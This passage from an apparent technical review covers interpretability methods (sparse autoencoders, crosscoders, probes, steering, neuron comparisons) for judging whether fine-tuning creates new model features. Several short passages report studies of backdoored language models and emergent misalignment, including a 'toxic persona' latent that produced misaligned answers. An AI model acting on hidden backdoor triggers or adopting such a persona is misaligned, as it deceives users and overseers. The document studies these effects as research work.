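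Plascencia trained 200 SAEs with a sparsity penalty, 20 for each of ten settings. Most had 256 latents, one for each feature. None of the 200 fully recovered the features, which required every feature to have its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Depending on the setting, the median feature's closest latent had an average similarity of 0.47 to 0.73, compared with about 0.35 for random directions. Yet the SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly.

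They could do this because 75 to 123 latents fired on a typical activation, more than the 64 dimensions of the space. With that many latents active, a dictionary can reconstruct almost any activation without finding the features.

Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents only raised the share of features with a close match from 0.1% to 3.6%. Doubling the amount of training made no difference in the setting where Plascencia tried it. Another 3,300 dictionaries, trained with a more common method, also produced no full recovery, though a third of them had only 128 latents, too few to succeed.

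These failures are consistent with the recovery principle, which applies only to dictionaries that use about the right number of latents. Plascencia points out that the simple encoder may be responsible, so the failures don't prove that training missed the best solution. With 256 directions in 64 dimensions, the features present at any moment interfere with one another. By a rough calculation, an encoder that measures a feature along the feature's own direction is typically off by about a third of the feature's strength. The true directions may not be the best ones for such an encoder. Whether the cause is the encoder or a missed solution, a feature can be present while training produces no latent for it.

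### A latent for every feature

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are present at a time, and each occurs in between 0.05% and 40% of activations. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, like "dog" under "animal".

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries with 4,096 latents and scored how well each latent detected its closest feature using F1, which is 1 if the latent fires on every occurrence of the feature and nowhere else. The best dictionary design averaged about 0.88, while linear probes averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained information that the dictionaries did not capture, even though every feature was a fixed direction.

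*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same benchmark with 16,384 latents, one for each feature. The table gives the average F1 on the rarest quarter of features.

| Design | Dead latents | F1 on the rarest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU (a learned firing threshold for each latent) | 8,092 | 0.19 |
| BatchTopK | 1,672 | 0.30 |
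| Matryoshka | 5,159 | 0.41 |
| ReLU with a penalty | 149 | 0.52 |
| Matching pursuit | 2 | 0.82 |
| BeFOND | 0.3 | 0.95 |

Matching pursuit picks one latent at a time and subtracts what it explains before picking the next. BeFOND, the researchers' own design, has no encoder. It uses repeated steps to determine which latents should fire, and latents with overlapping directions can suppress one another during those steps.

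The first four designs performed poorly even though each had a latent available for every feature. Dead latents explain part of this. When the researchers modified three of the designs to keep latents alive and retuned their sparsity, BatchTopK rose to 0.59, JumpReLU to 0.73 and Matryoshka to 0.85, each in a single run.

Rare features are also slow to learn, because a latent learns its feature only from activations that contain it. The rarest feature here occurred about 100,000 times in 200 million training activations. Vafaii and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which the latents that fire are already settled. If the most common feature is 800 times as frequent as the rarest, as in this benchmark, ordinary gradient descent takes at least 800 times as long to correct the slowest-learning direction as the fastest. For Adam, which is commonly used to train SAEs, a similar calculation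 gives a ratio of at least 28. A wide dictionary may therefore have room for a rare feature but need much longer training to learn it.

The benchmark results look much better than Plascencia's, partly because partial success raises an F1 score, while Plascencia required a close match for all 256 features at once. None of the designs in the table would have passed that test. When Vafaii and colleagues paired latents with features, the average cosine similarity was between 0.48 and 0.65 for the first four designs and 0.90 for BeFOND.

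But the dictionaries also differed in sparsity. In the benchmark, about 20 to 45 latents fired in the first four designs for the 34 features present, while in Plascencia's at least ten times as many latents fired as there were features. A penalty alone does not explain Plascencia's result, since the ReLU design with a penalty did best of those four once the researchers tuned it to fire about 35 latents. The features in the benchmark also interfere less. The same rough calculation gives a typical error there of about a fifth of a feature's strength.

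For a width sweep, the choice of dictionary design may therefore matter as much as the number of latents. With 4,096 latents, matching pursuit matched the true directions slightly less well than BatchTopK, but with 16,384 it did far better. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, Vafaii and colleagues widened dictionaries from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents and tested how accurately a single latent could identify a concept. BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries improved by only about 0.6 percentage points, and BeFOND by 1.8. BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK, which would make a sweep slow.

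### Interpreting a latent that appears

If a wider dictionary trained only on the base model gains a latent that matches the one from the fine-tuned model, the latent's direction cannot have come from the fine-tuned model. The match is also unlikely to be chance. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and in a space of that size, the closest of a million random directions to any given direction would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

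However, latents are not random directions. A wide dictionary has many latents for related concepts, so the match might represent a similar concept, such as apologies in general instead of admissions of a mistake. Researchers should therefore run both models on the same texts and check that the two latents fire on the same ones. A convincing label is not enough to confirm the match. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) fixed either the directions or the firing patterns of some SAEs at random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

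If the latent matches the feature well in both direction and firing, it is strong evidence that fine-tuning did not create the feature in the strictest sense. Fine-tuning may still have strengthened the feature or connected it to new behaviour.

### Interpreting a latent that stays missing

If the latent never appears, the sweep can only set an upper limit on how common and strong a feature the dictionaries missed could be. In the invented sweep, 95% of the controls had a latent at the largest width, so the base model probably lacked a feature as common and as strong as the controls. It could still have had the same feature at a fifth of the strength.

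A larger dictionary may not help at all for some features. Suppose that in the dictionary's training text, the base model's feature for admitting a mistake always occurs with its feature for apologising. A base dictionary of any size can then represent both with one latent. If fine-tuning teaches the model to admit mistakes without apologising, the fine-tuned model's dictionary will gain a separate latent that looks new. Researchers would need text in which the base model represents one feature without the other to find the old feature.

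Large dictionaries still leave some reconstruction error, and a feature may also remain there. The controls would not reveal this if they were all concepts that dictionaries represent easily. If a feature is curved, very weak or spread over many directions, a missing latent is weak evidence that the base model lacks the feature, even when every control has a latent.

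## Which tests separate a missing dictionary entry from a missing feature?

When even a wide dictionary has no latent for a concept, researchers can still look for the concept in the base model by training a classifier on labelled examples, pushing the base model's activations along a direction from the fine-tuned model, or comparing the two models neuron by neuron. Each of these tests can also miss a feature, so a failed search is weak evidence that the feature is absent until researchers know how often the same test finds features that are present.

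### Linear probes on the base model

To train a linear probe, researchers collect texts that show the concept and similar texts that don't, and record the base model's activations on both. They then fit a direction w and an offset c so that w · x + c is positive for activations x from the first group and negative for those from the second. If the concept is admitting a mistake, the first group could be messages in which the writer concedes an error, and the second could be messages in which the writer denies one.

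A probe is trained on labels for a particular concept, so it can find that concept's feature even when a dictionary has used its latents for other concepts. In *SynthSAEBench*, probes detected common artificial features more accurately than the best dictionary's latents did.

But a probe can also succeed when the model represents nothing relevant. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 coordinates, so a probe with an offset has 2,305 adjustable numbers. Even with random labels, it can almost always separate 2,305 examples perfectly, and it can separate 4,610 about half the time. Only its accuracy on new examples is therefore evidence that the model represents the feature.

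A probe may also do well on new examples just by recognising words such as "sorry". Researchers can check for this by training a classifier on the words alone. If the probe scores 92% and the word classifier 89%, using the activations improves little on using the words. Researchers can also run a control task, giving each word an arbitrary label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe does nearly as well on arbitrary labels as on real ones, its score on the real labels mostly reflects memorisation.

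If a probe passes these checks, the information is readable from the base model's activations, but the model may not have a separate feature for it. For example, a base model might have one feature for errors and another, perpendicular to it, for the writer's own actions, each with strength 0 or 1. A probe that adds the two strengths and subtracts 1.5 gives a positive number only when both are present. It detects admissions of a mistake perfectly even though the base model has no separate feature for them, so fine-tuning could still have created one.

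The base model may contain the information without using it. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to find many properties in activations, and Barez and colleagues urge care about what the presence of information proves. To test for use, researchers can remove the direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. For a direction v of length one, they replace each activation x with x − (x · v)v.

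Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, removed directions in this way from language models fine-tuned to handle images. They removed each direction at every layer so that later layers could not rebuild it. Removing one of the top directions for spatial relations lowered accuracy on matching spatial questions by 6 to 31 percentage points, but changed accuracy on general questions about images by at most 1.5 points. The second measurement matters because damaging the whole model would also lower spatial accuracy.

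To find out whether a feature predates fine-tuning, researchers have to remove its direction in the base model. If the model's behaviour changes selectively, it was already using the direction. If nothing changes, the model may not use the direction, or other directions may carry the same information.

A probe that fails on the base model is weaker evidence than one that succeeds. The concept may be readable at another layer, or the examples may not activate it. The model may also represent the concept in a way that a linear probe cannot separate. For example, if the days of the week lie in order on a circle, no straight line can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days.

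Researchers can learn more by training a second probe on the fine-tuned model with the same texts and applying it to the base model. If it works on both models, they probably represent the concept along similar directions. If it fails on the base model but the base model's own probe succeeds, fine-tuning may have rotated an existing direction. If a probe works only when trained on the fine-tuned model's activations, fine-tuning made the information linearly readable on those texts, which is the best evidence probes can give that the feature is new.

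### Steering the base model

A steering test adds the apparently new latent's decoder direction d to the base model's activation x, giving x + αd, where α sets the strength. If the base model then behaves like the fine-tuned one, its later layers can already respond to that direction. The exclusivity score and the base-model tests in *Delta-Crosscoder* both rely on this kind of response.

However, the researchers supply the direction, and that direction can itself produce the behavior. A direction that simply raises the probability of the word "Wait" would make almost any related model write "Wait", even one that had never used it. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, saw something similar in a reasoning model based on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a crosscoder with 32,768 latents and picked the 50 that most promoted "wait". Steering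 with many of these quickly produced strings of repeated "wait"s, and their best guess is that these latents contribute directly to the word. They steered only the reasoning model, so their results do not show how the base model would respond.

Steering tests also need random directions for comparison. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied image generators from which earlier methods had supposedly erased a concept. Although they studied erased concepts rather than new features, they also asked whether a model that doesn't show a concept still has it. They took a direction for the concept from the original generator and added it to the edited one. As a control, they gave the same values to an equal number of randomly chosen latents.

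After four of the five erasure methods, a detector found bicycles in every test image with the chosen latents and in none with random latents. After the fifth, it found them in 81% of images with the chosen latents and 44% with random ones, so the 81% alone would overstate the effect of the chosen latents. The detector also accepted some images that contained only textures or parts typical of the concept, rather than the whole object.

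When steering restored an erased concept, Shi, Wei and colleagues leave open whether the concept was still in the model. The edited generator might have kept a weakened version, or lost only the pathway that normally activates it, but it might also have built the image from the information they supplied. They could not restore Monet's style after any of the six erasure methods, but they limit this result to the direction and dose they tested.

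How researchers measure the response also matters. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. The team built a probe direction from six questions Anthropic had used to detect such models, but it steered the models no better than random directions did. A direction computed from the trigger itself did better. They also found that multiple-choice tests could miss damage steering did to a model's written answers.

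A steering test can miss a feature that the base model has. In the backtracking study by Ward and colleagues, a vector from the base model's own activations made the reasoning model backtrack but not the base model, so steering only the base model would have missed that direction.

Researchers can measure d · x on ordinary text to see whether the base model's activations move along the direction without steering. If steering works only at a strength of 8 and d · x never exceeds 2 on that text, the steered response shows how the model behaves under unusual conditions. If d · x reaches 8 on forum apologies, researchers can read those texts and check whether they fit the concept.

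### A dictionary trained only on the base model

Researchers can also train a dictionary on the base model alone and apply it unchanged to both models. The dictionary's directions cannot come from the fine-tuned model, so a latent that fires on the concept in the base model is good evidence that the feature existed before fine-tuning. Comparing how strongly and how often the latent fires in the two models shows what fine-tuning changed.

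In OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, the best-known example of this approach, steering the original GPT-4o with the "toxic persona" latent produced misaligned answers. The direction therefore had this effect before the model was fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code. Since the latent became more active during fine-tuning, the simplest explanation is that fine-tuning activated an existing feature in situations where it had previously been inactive.

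But a fixed dictionary can also make a new feature look old. If fine-tuning adds a direction whose cosine similarity with an old latent is 0.3, the old latent will have a measured strength of 1.5 whenever the new feature has strength 5. Researchers will see an old latent becoming more active. Steering the model away from that latent also removes part of the new direction, so it may reduce the new behaviour.

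Reconstruction error can distinguish the two cases. If fine-tuning only strengthened the old feature, the dictionary should reconstruct the extra activation well. In the example, the part of the new direction that the old latent does not cover adds about 22.8 to the squared error. Researchers can run both models on the same text and check whether the base dictionary's error is higher for the fine-tuned model. A rise shows where to look for a new feature, but it does not prove that there is one, since an old feature that the dictionary never captured may have grown stronger.

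The results of OpenAI's steering of the original GPT-4o are harder to explain by overlap, because that model had none of the directions that the bad fine-tuning might have added. The evidence that the toxic persona direction existed before fine-tuning is therefore stronger than the evidence that it accounts for everything fine-tuning changed.

If a base-only dictionary has no latent for the concept, the usual doubts about recall apply.

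### Staged dictionary fine-tuning

The staged method of Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) separates the effect of new text from the effect of the new model. Researchers start with a dictionary trained on the base model's activations for ordinary text. They continue training it first on the base model's activations for the new text, such as conversations, and then on the fine-tuned model's activations for the same text. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so they can follow its decoder direction from stage to stage without matching two separately trained dictionaries.

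| When the text changes | When the model changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Direction turns | Direction stays | The new text revealed something the base model already represented |
| Direction stays | Direction turns | Fine-tuning rotated the feature, or another feature took over the latent |
| Direction stays | Direction stays | The direction is old, though its strength may have changed |

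The refusal direction in Qwen shows why the first stage is useful. Training a base-model dictionary on conversations was enough to give it a latent close to that direction. In a staged comparison, we would expect such a latent to appear when the text changed, before the fine-tuned model was involved. A researcher who changed the text and the model together would see only the final result and might credit fine-tuning with the latent.

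If a latent's direction rotates only when the model changes, new text did not cause the rotation. But a dictionary with a fixed number of latents has to reuse an old latent to represent a new feature, so the old feature can appear to have rotated when another feature has replaced it. A latent can also switch to a feature that the base model already had if fine-tuning strengthens that feature. Researchers can test for both cases by probing the base model along the latent's final direction.

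Latents also drift with further training, even if nothing else changes. To measure this drift, researchers can train a second copy of the dictionary for the same number of additional steps on the base model and the new text. Only movement beyond the drift in that copy is evidence of a change in the model. Researchers can also switch the model first and the text second, since a real change in the model should appear in either order.

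Batra and colleagues used a related method to compare language models with versions that can process images. They adapted existing base-model dictionaries to the new models' activations on 50,000 pairs of images and questions. For each new model, they trained one version of the dictionary on text tokens, one on image tokens and one on both. The text-only versions stayed closest to the original dictionary, while the other two rotated more in early layers. All three versions were trained on the same model's activations, so the difference came from the tokens.

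They classed a latent as adapted if it responded to visual input and the cosine similarity between its new and original directions was in the lowest 25%. This selected about 5%, 20% and 13% of the latents in their three model families. These percentages do not estimate how many features changed, because there is always a lowest 25%, even if training hardly changed the model. Their procedure also introduces the new model and the new kind of text together, which the staged method is meant to avoid.

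### Planted features and the value of a failed search

All of these searches can fail even if the base model has the feature. To estimate how often that happens, researchers can plant known features. They choose a direction v, scale it by s, and add sv to the base model's activations on a small share p of tokens. They then train a dictionary on the altered activations and check whether any latent has a similar direction to v and fires on the tokens where v was added. If they plant 20 features and find 12, the estimated recall is 60%.

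The planted features should be about as common and as strong as the one in question. A random direction that appears independently of everything else and always has the same strength is probably easier to find than most real features. Researchers can make the test more realistic by planting features that vary in strength, lie along a curve, or usually occur with an existing feature. They should also search for features they did not plant, to measure the search's false positive rate.

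Researchers can also fine-tune a model to have a known behaviour and check whether the method finds it. *Delta-Crosscoder* did this with ten models. This tests the whole comparison between models, but it measures how well a method detects a known change, which may differ from how well it detects features already in the base model.

Once researchers have an estimate of recall, they can calculate what a failed search is worth. Let r be the recall, and suppose that they start out thinking the feature is equally likely to be present or absent. If it is absent and there are no false alarms, the search always fails. If it is present, the search fails with probability 1 − r. After a failed search, the probability that the feature is absent is therefore

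0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

This is 71% with a recall of 60%, but only 51% with a recall of 5%. At 5% recall, the researchers have learned almost nothing from the search.

The result also depends on the starting probability that the base model lacks the feature. Many researchers think that fine-tuning mostly reuses what the base model already has, so they might start at 20%. Whatever the starting odds, a failed search multiplies the odds of presence to absence by 1 − r.

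| Recall | Chance of absence, starting from 50% | Chance of absence, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 21% |
| 60% | 71% | 38% |
| 95% | 95% | 83% |

Planting only a few features leaves the estimate of recall uncertain. Finding 12 of 20 planted features is consistent with a true recall of about 39% to 78%. If a feature was equally likely to be present or absent before the search, failing to find it raises the probability that it is absent to between 62% and 82%.

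False alarms weaken the evidence from both failed and successful searches. If a search has a recall of 60% but falsely detects 20% of absent features, a failed search raises the chance of absence from 50% to only 67%, and a successful one raises the chance of presence from 50% to 75%. A search that detects absent features at the same rate as present ones provides no information.

Combining tests helps compensate for low recall, but it helps less when the tests tend to miss the same features. Two independent searches with a recall of 60% would both miss a real feature only 16% of the time, so two failures would raise the chance that the feature is absent to 86%. If the second search finds only a fifth of the features that the first one missed, that chance is 76%. A probe and a dictionary probably work better together than two dictionaries, because a probe can find a feature that is too rare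 to have its own latent. Neither is likely to find a concept that the chosen texts never activate.

### Comparing individual neurons

Researchers can avoid learned dictionaries by comparing the models' neurons, which are the hidden units in a layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately. Each neuron computes a number from the current activation, multiplies a fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result to the activation. Fine-tuning normally starts from the base model's weights and changes them gradually, so each neuron in one model corresponds to the neuron at the same position in the other. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on matching latents or on a dictionary's random seed.

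Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata from October 2026, argues that they seemed to do so mostly because the models were older and the tools were weak. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job.

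*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct helps produce "John" when the text concerns either the Gospel writer or John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The inputs have little in common, but the neuron makes the same contribution to the output. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

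Other results make neurons look more useful than researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE latents do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied in a Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

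Researchers can test whether a feature is new by finding the neurons behind the fine-tuned behaviour and examining the same neurons in the base model. If those neurons already promoted related words there, fine-tuning probably reused them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) applies this test to models in which fine-tuning produced backdoors, emergent misalignment or preferences learned from seemingly unrelated data. It concludes that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining.

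A comparison in which no neuron seems to have changed is harder to interpret, because many small changes can add up to a new direction. Suppose that 1,000 neurons have output vectors of length one, and that fine-tuning adds 0.002 to each along the same new direction. When all of them fire at strength 1, the new direction has strength 2. Yet the cosine similarity between each neuron's old and new output vectors is above 0.99999, so someone examining the neurons one by one would see no change.

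Concepts may often depend on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally relate to the fact. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The same researchers plan a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

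Neurons can also gain new responses during training. Cammarata describes one that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. If fine-tuning adds a response like this to an existing neuron, the neuron comparison shows where the response came from, but researchers still have to decide whether to count it as a new feature. The comparison also leaves out what attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, write directly into the activations.

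### Testing a claim about reinforcement learning

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, April 2026) shows how much these checks can matter. It compares two ways of training two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), it received a reward only for correct final answers. RL often improved performance outside mathematics too. On a common-sense test, the smaller model's score rose from 20.1% to 50.5% after RL, but was 19.6% after SFT.

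The researchers compared the models with crosscoders and concluded that SFT introduces many specialised features, while RL introduces few and largely preserves the base model's. They judged whether a feature was new by dividing the length of its decoder direction in the tuned model by the sum of its lengths in the tuned and base models. A value near 1 marks a feature as unique to the tuned model, and they highlighted the many SFT latents above 0.8. At 0.8, however, the base direction is still a quarter as long as the tuned one.

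Their crosscoders used the original L1 penalty with a weight of 2, which lowers each feature's reconstructed strength by 1 in each model, to a minimum of zero. A feature with strength 3 in the tuned model and 1 in the base model should score 0.75. After the penalty, the strengths are 2 and 0, and the score is 1. How often this happened depends on the scale of the activations, but Minder and colleagues found that at least about half of the "new" latents were false in crosscoders of this design.

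The paper gives the dictionary's width only as a symbol, so readers cannot estimate how rare a feature the dictionary could find. The training text consisted of 200 million tokens of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and 200 million tokens of general text. The DeepSeek-R1 text is probably closer to the solutions that the SFT model learned to imitate than to the RL model's own answers. If so, the crosscoders had a better chance of finding features that SFT changed than features that RL changed.

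The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was also 50 times as high for SFT as for RL. SFT may only have changed the strengths of existing features more than RL did, and an L1 crosscoder can turn such changes into apparently new latents. The finding that the two methods change a model differently may well be right, but the number of exclusive latents is poor evidence that SFT creates features.

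Shi, Han and colleagues also trained separate crosscoders at five points during training and ranked the latents at each point by how specific they were to the tuned model. The top 50 latents overlapped heavily across points for SFT, but hardly at all for RL until late in training. They took this as a sign that RL keeps reorganising features. But if RL creates almost no exclusive features, small chance differences in dictionary training may determine which latents reach the top 50, and the overlap would be low even if RL reorganised nothing.

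To explain why RL generalises, they used a different criterion. They took questions outside mathematics that the RL model answered correctly and the base model got wrong, and looked for latents that were more active in the RL model on all five tests. They found 50 such latents for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one. These latents need not be new, since a shared feature that RL strengthened would also meet this criterion.

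The researchers then tested whether the latents had a causal effect. Switching them off made the RL models fail 14 to 46% of these questions. Setting them to a fixed high value in the base models let those models correctly answer 12.5 to 56% of the questions they had previously got wrong. The researchers conclude that the base models already had the necessary knowledge but did not normally activate it.

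However, the selection of questions makes both results hard to interpret. The base models had got every question wrong and the RL models had got every one right, so any disturbance that changed their answers could only raise the base models' scores and lower the RL models' scores. Two of the tests, PIQA and LogiQA, played no part in choosing the latents. PIQA questions have two options, so guessing would fix half of the base models' mistakes, but raising the latents fixed only 28% and 33%. LogiQA questions have four options, and raising the latents fixed 23% and 24% of the mistakes, about as many as guessing would.

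Raising the latents worked better on SciQ, a science test with four options, where it fixed 38% and 56% of the mistakes. But the researchers report no comparison with random latents, which would show how many mistakes any similar disturbance fixes. Some of the selected questions may also reflect chance differences between the models. On the common-sense test, the larger RL model scored lower overall than its base model, 76.1% against 77.6%, yet the questions that only the RL model got right counted as examples of generalisation.

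The paper reports no probes on the base models, no width sweep and no Latent Scaling. The most useful next step would be to repeat both interventions with random latents that are about as active as the chosen ones. Researchers could also check whether the chosen latents fire in the base models on questions those models already answer correctly. If they do, and removing them there causes mistakes, the base models were using them before RL.
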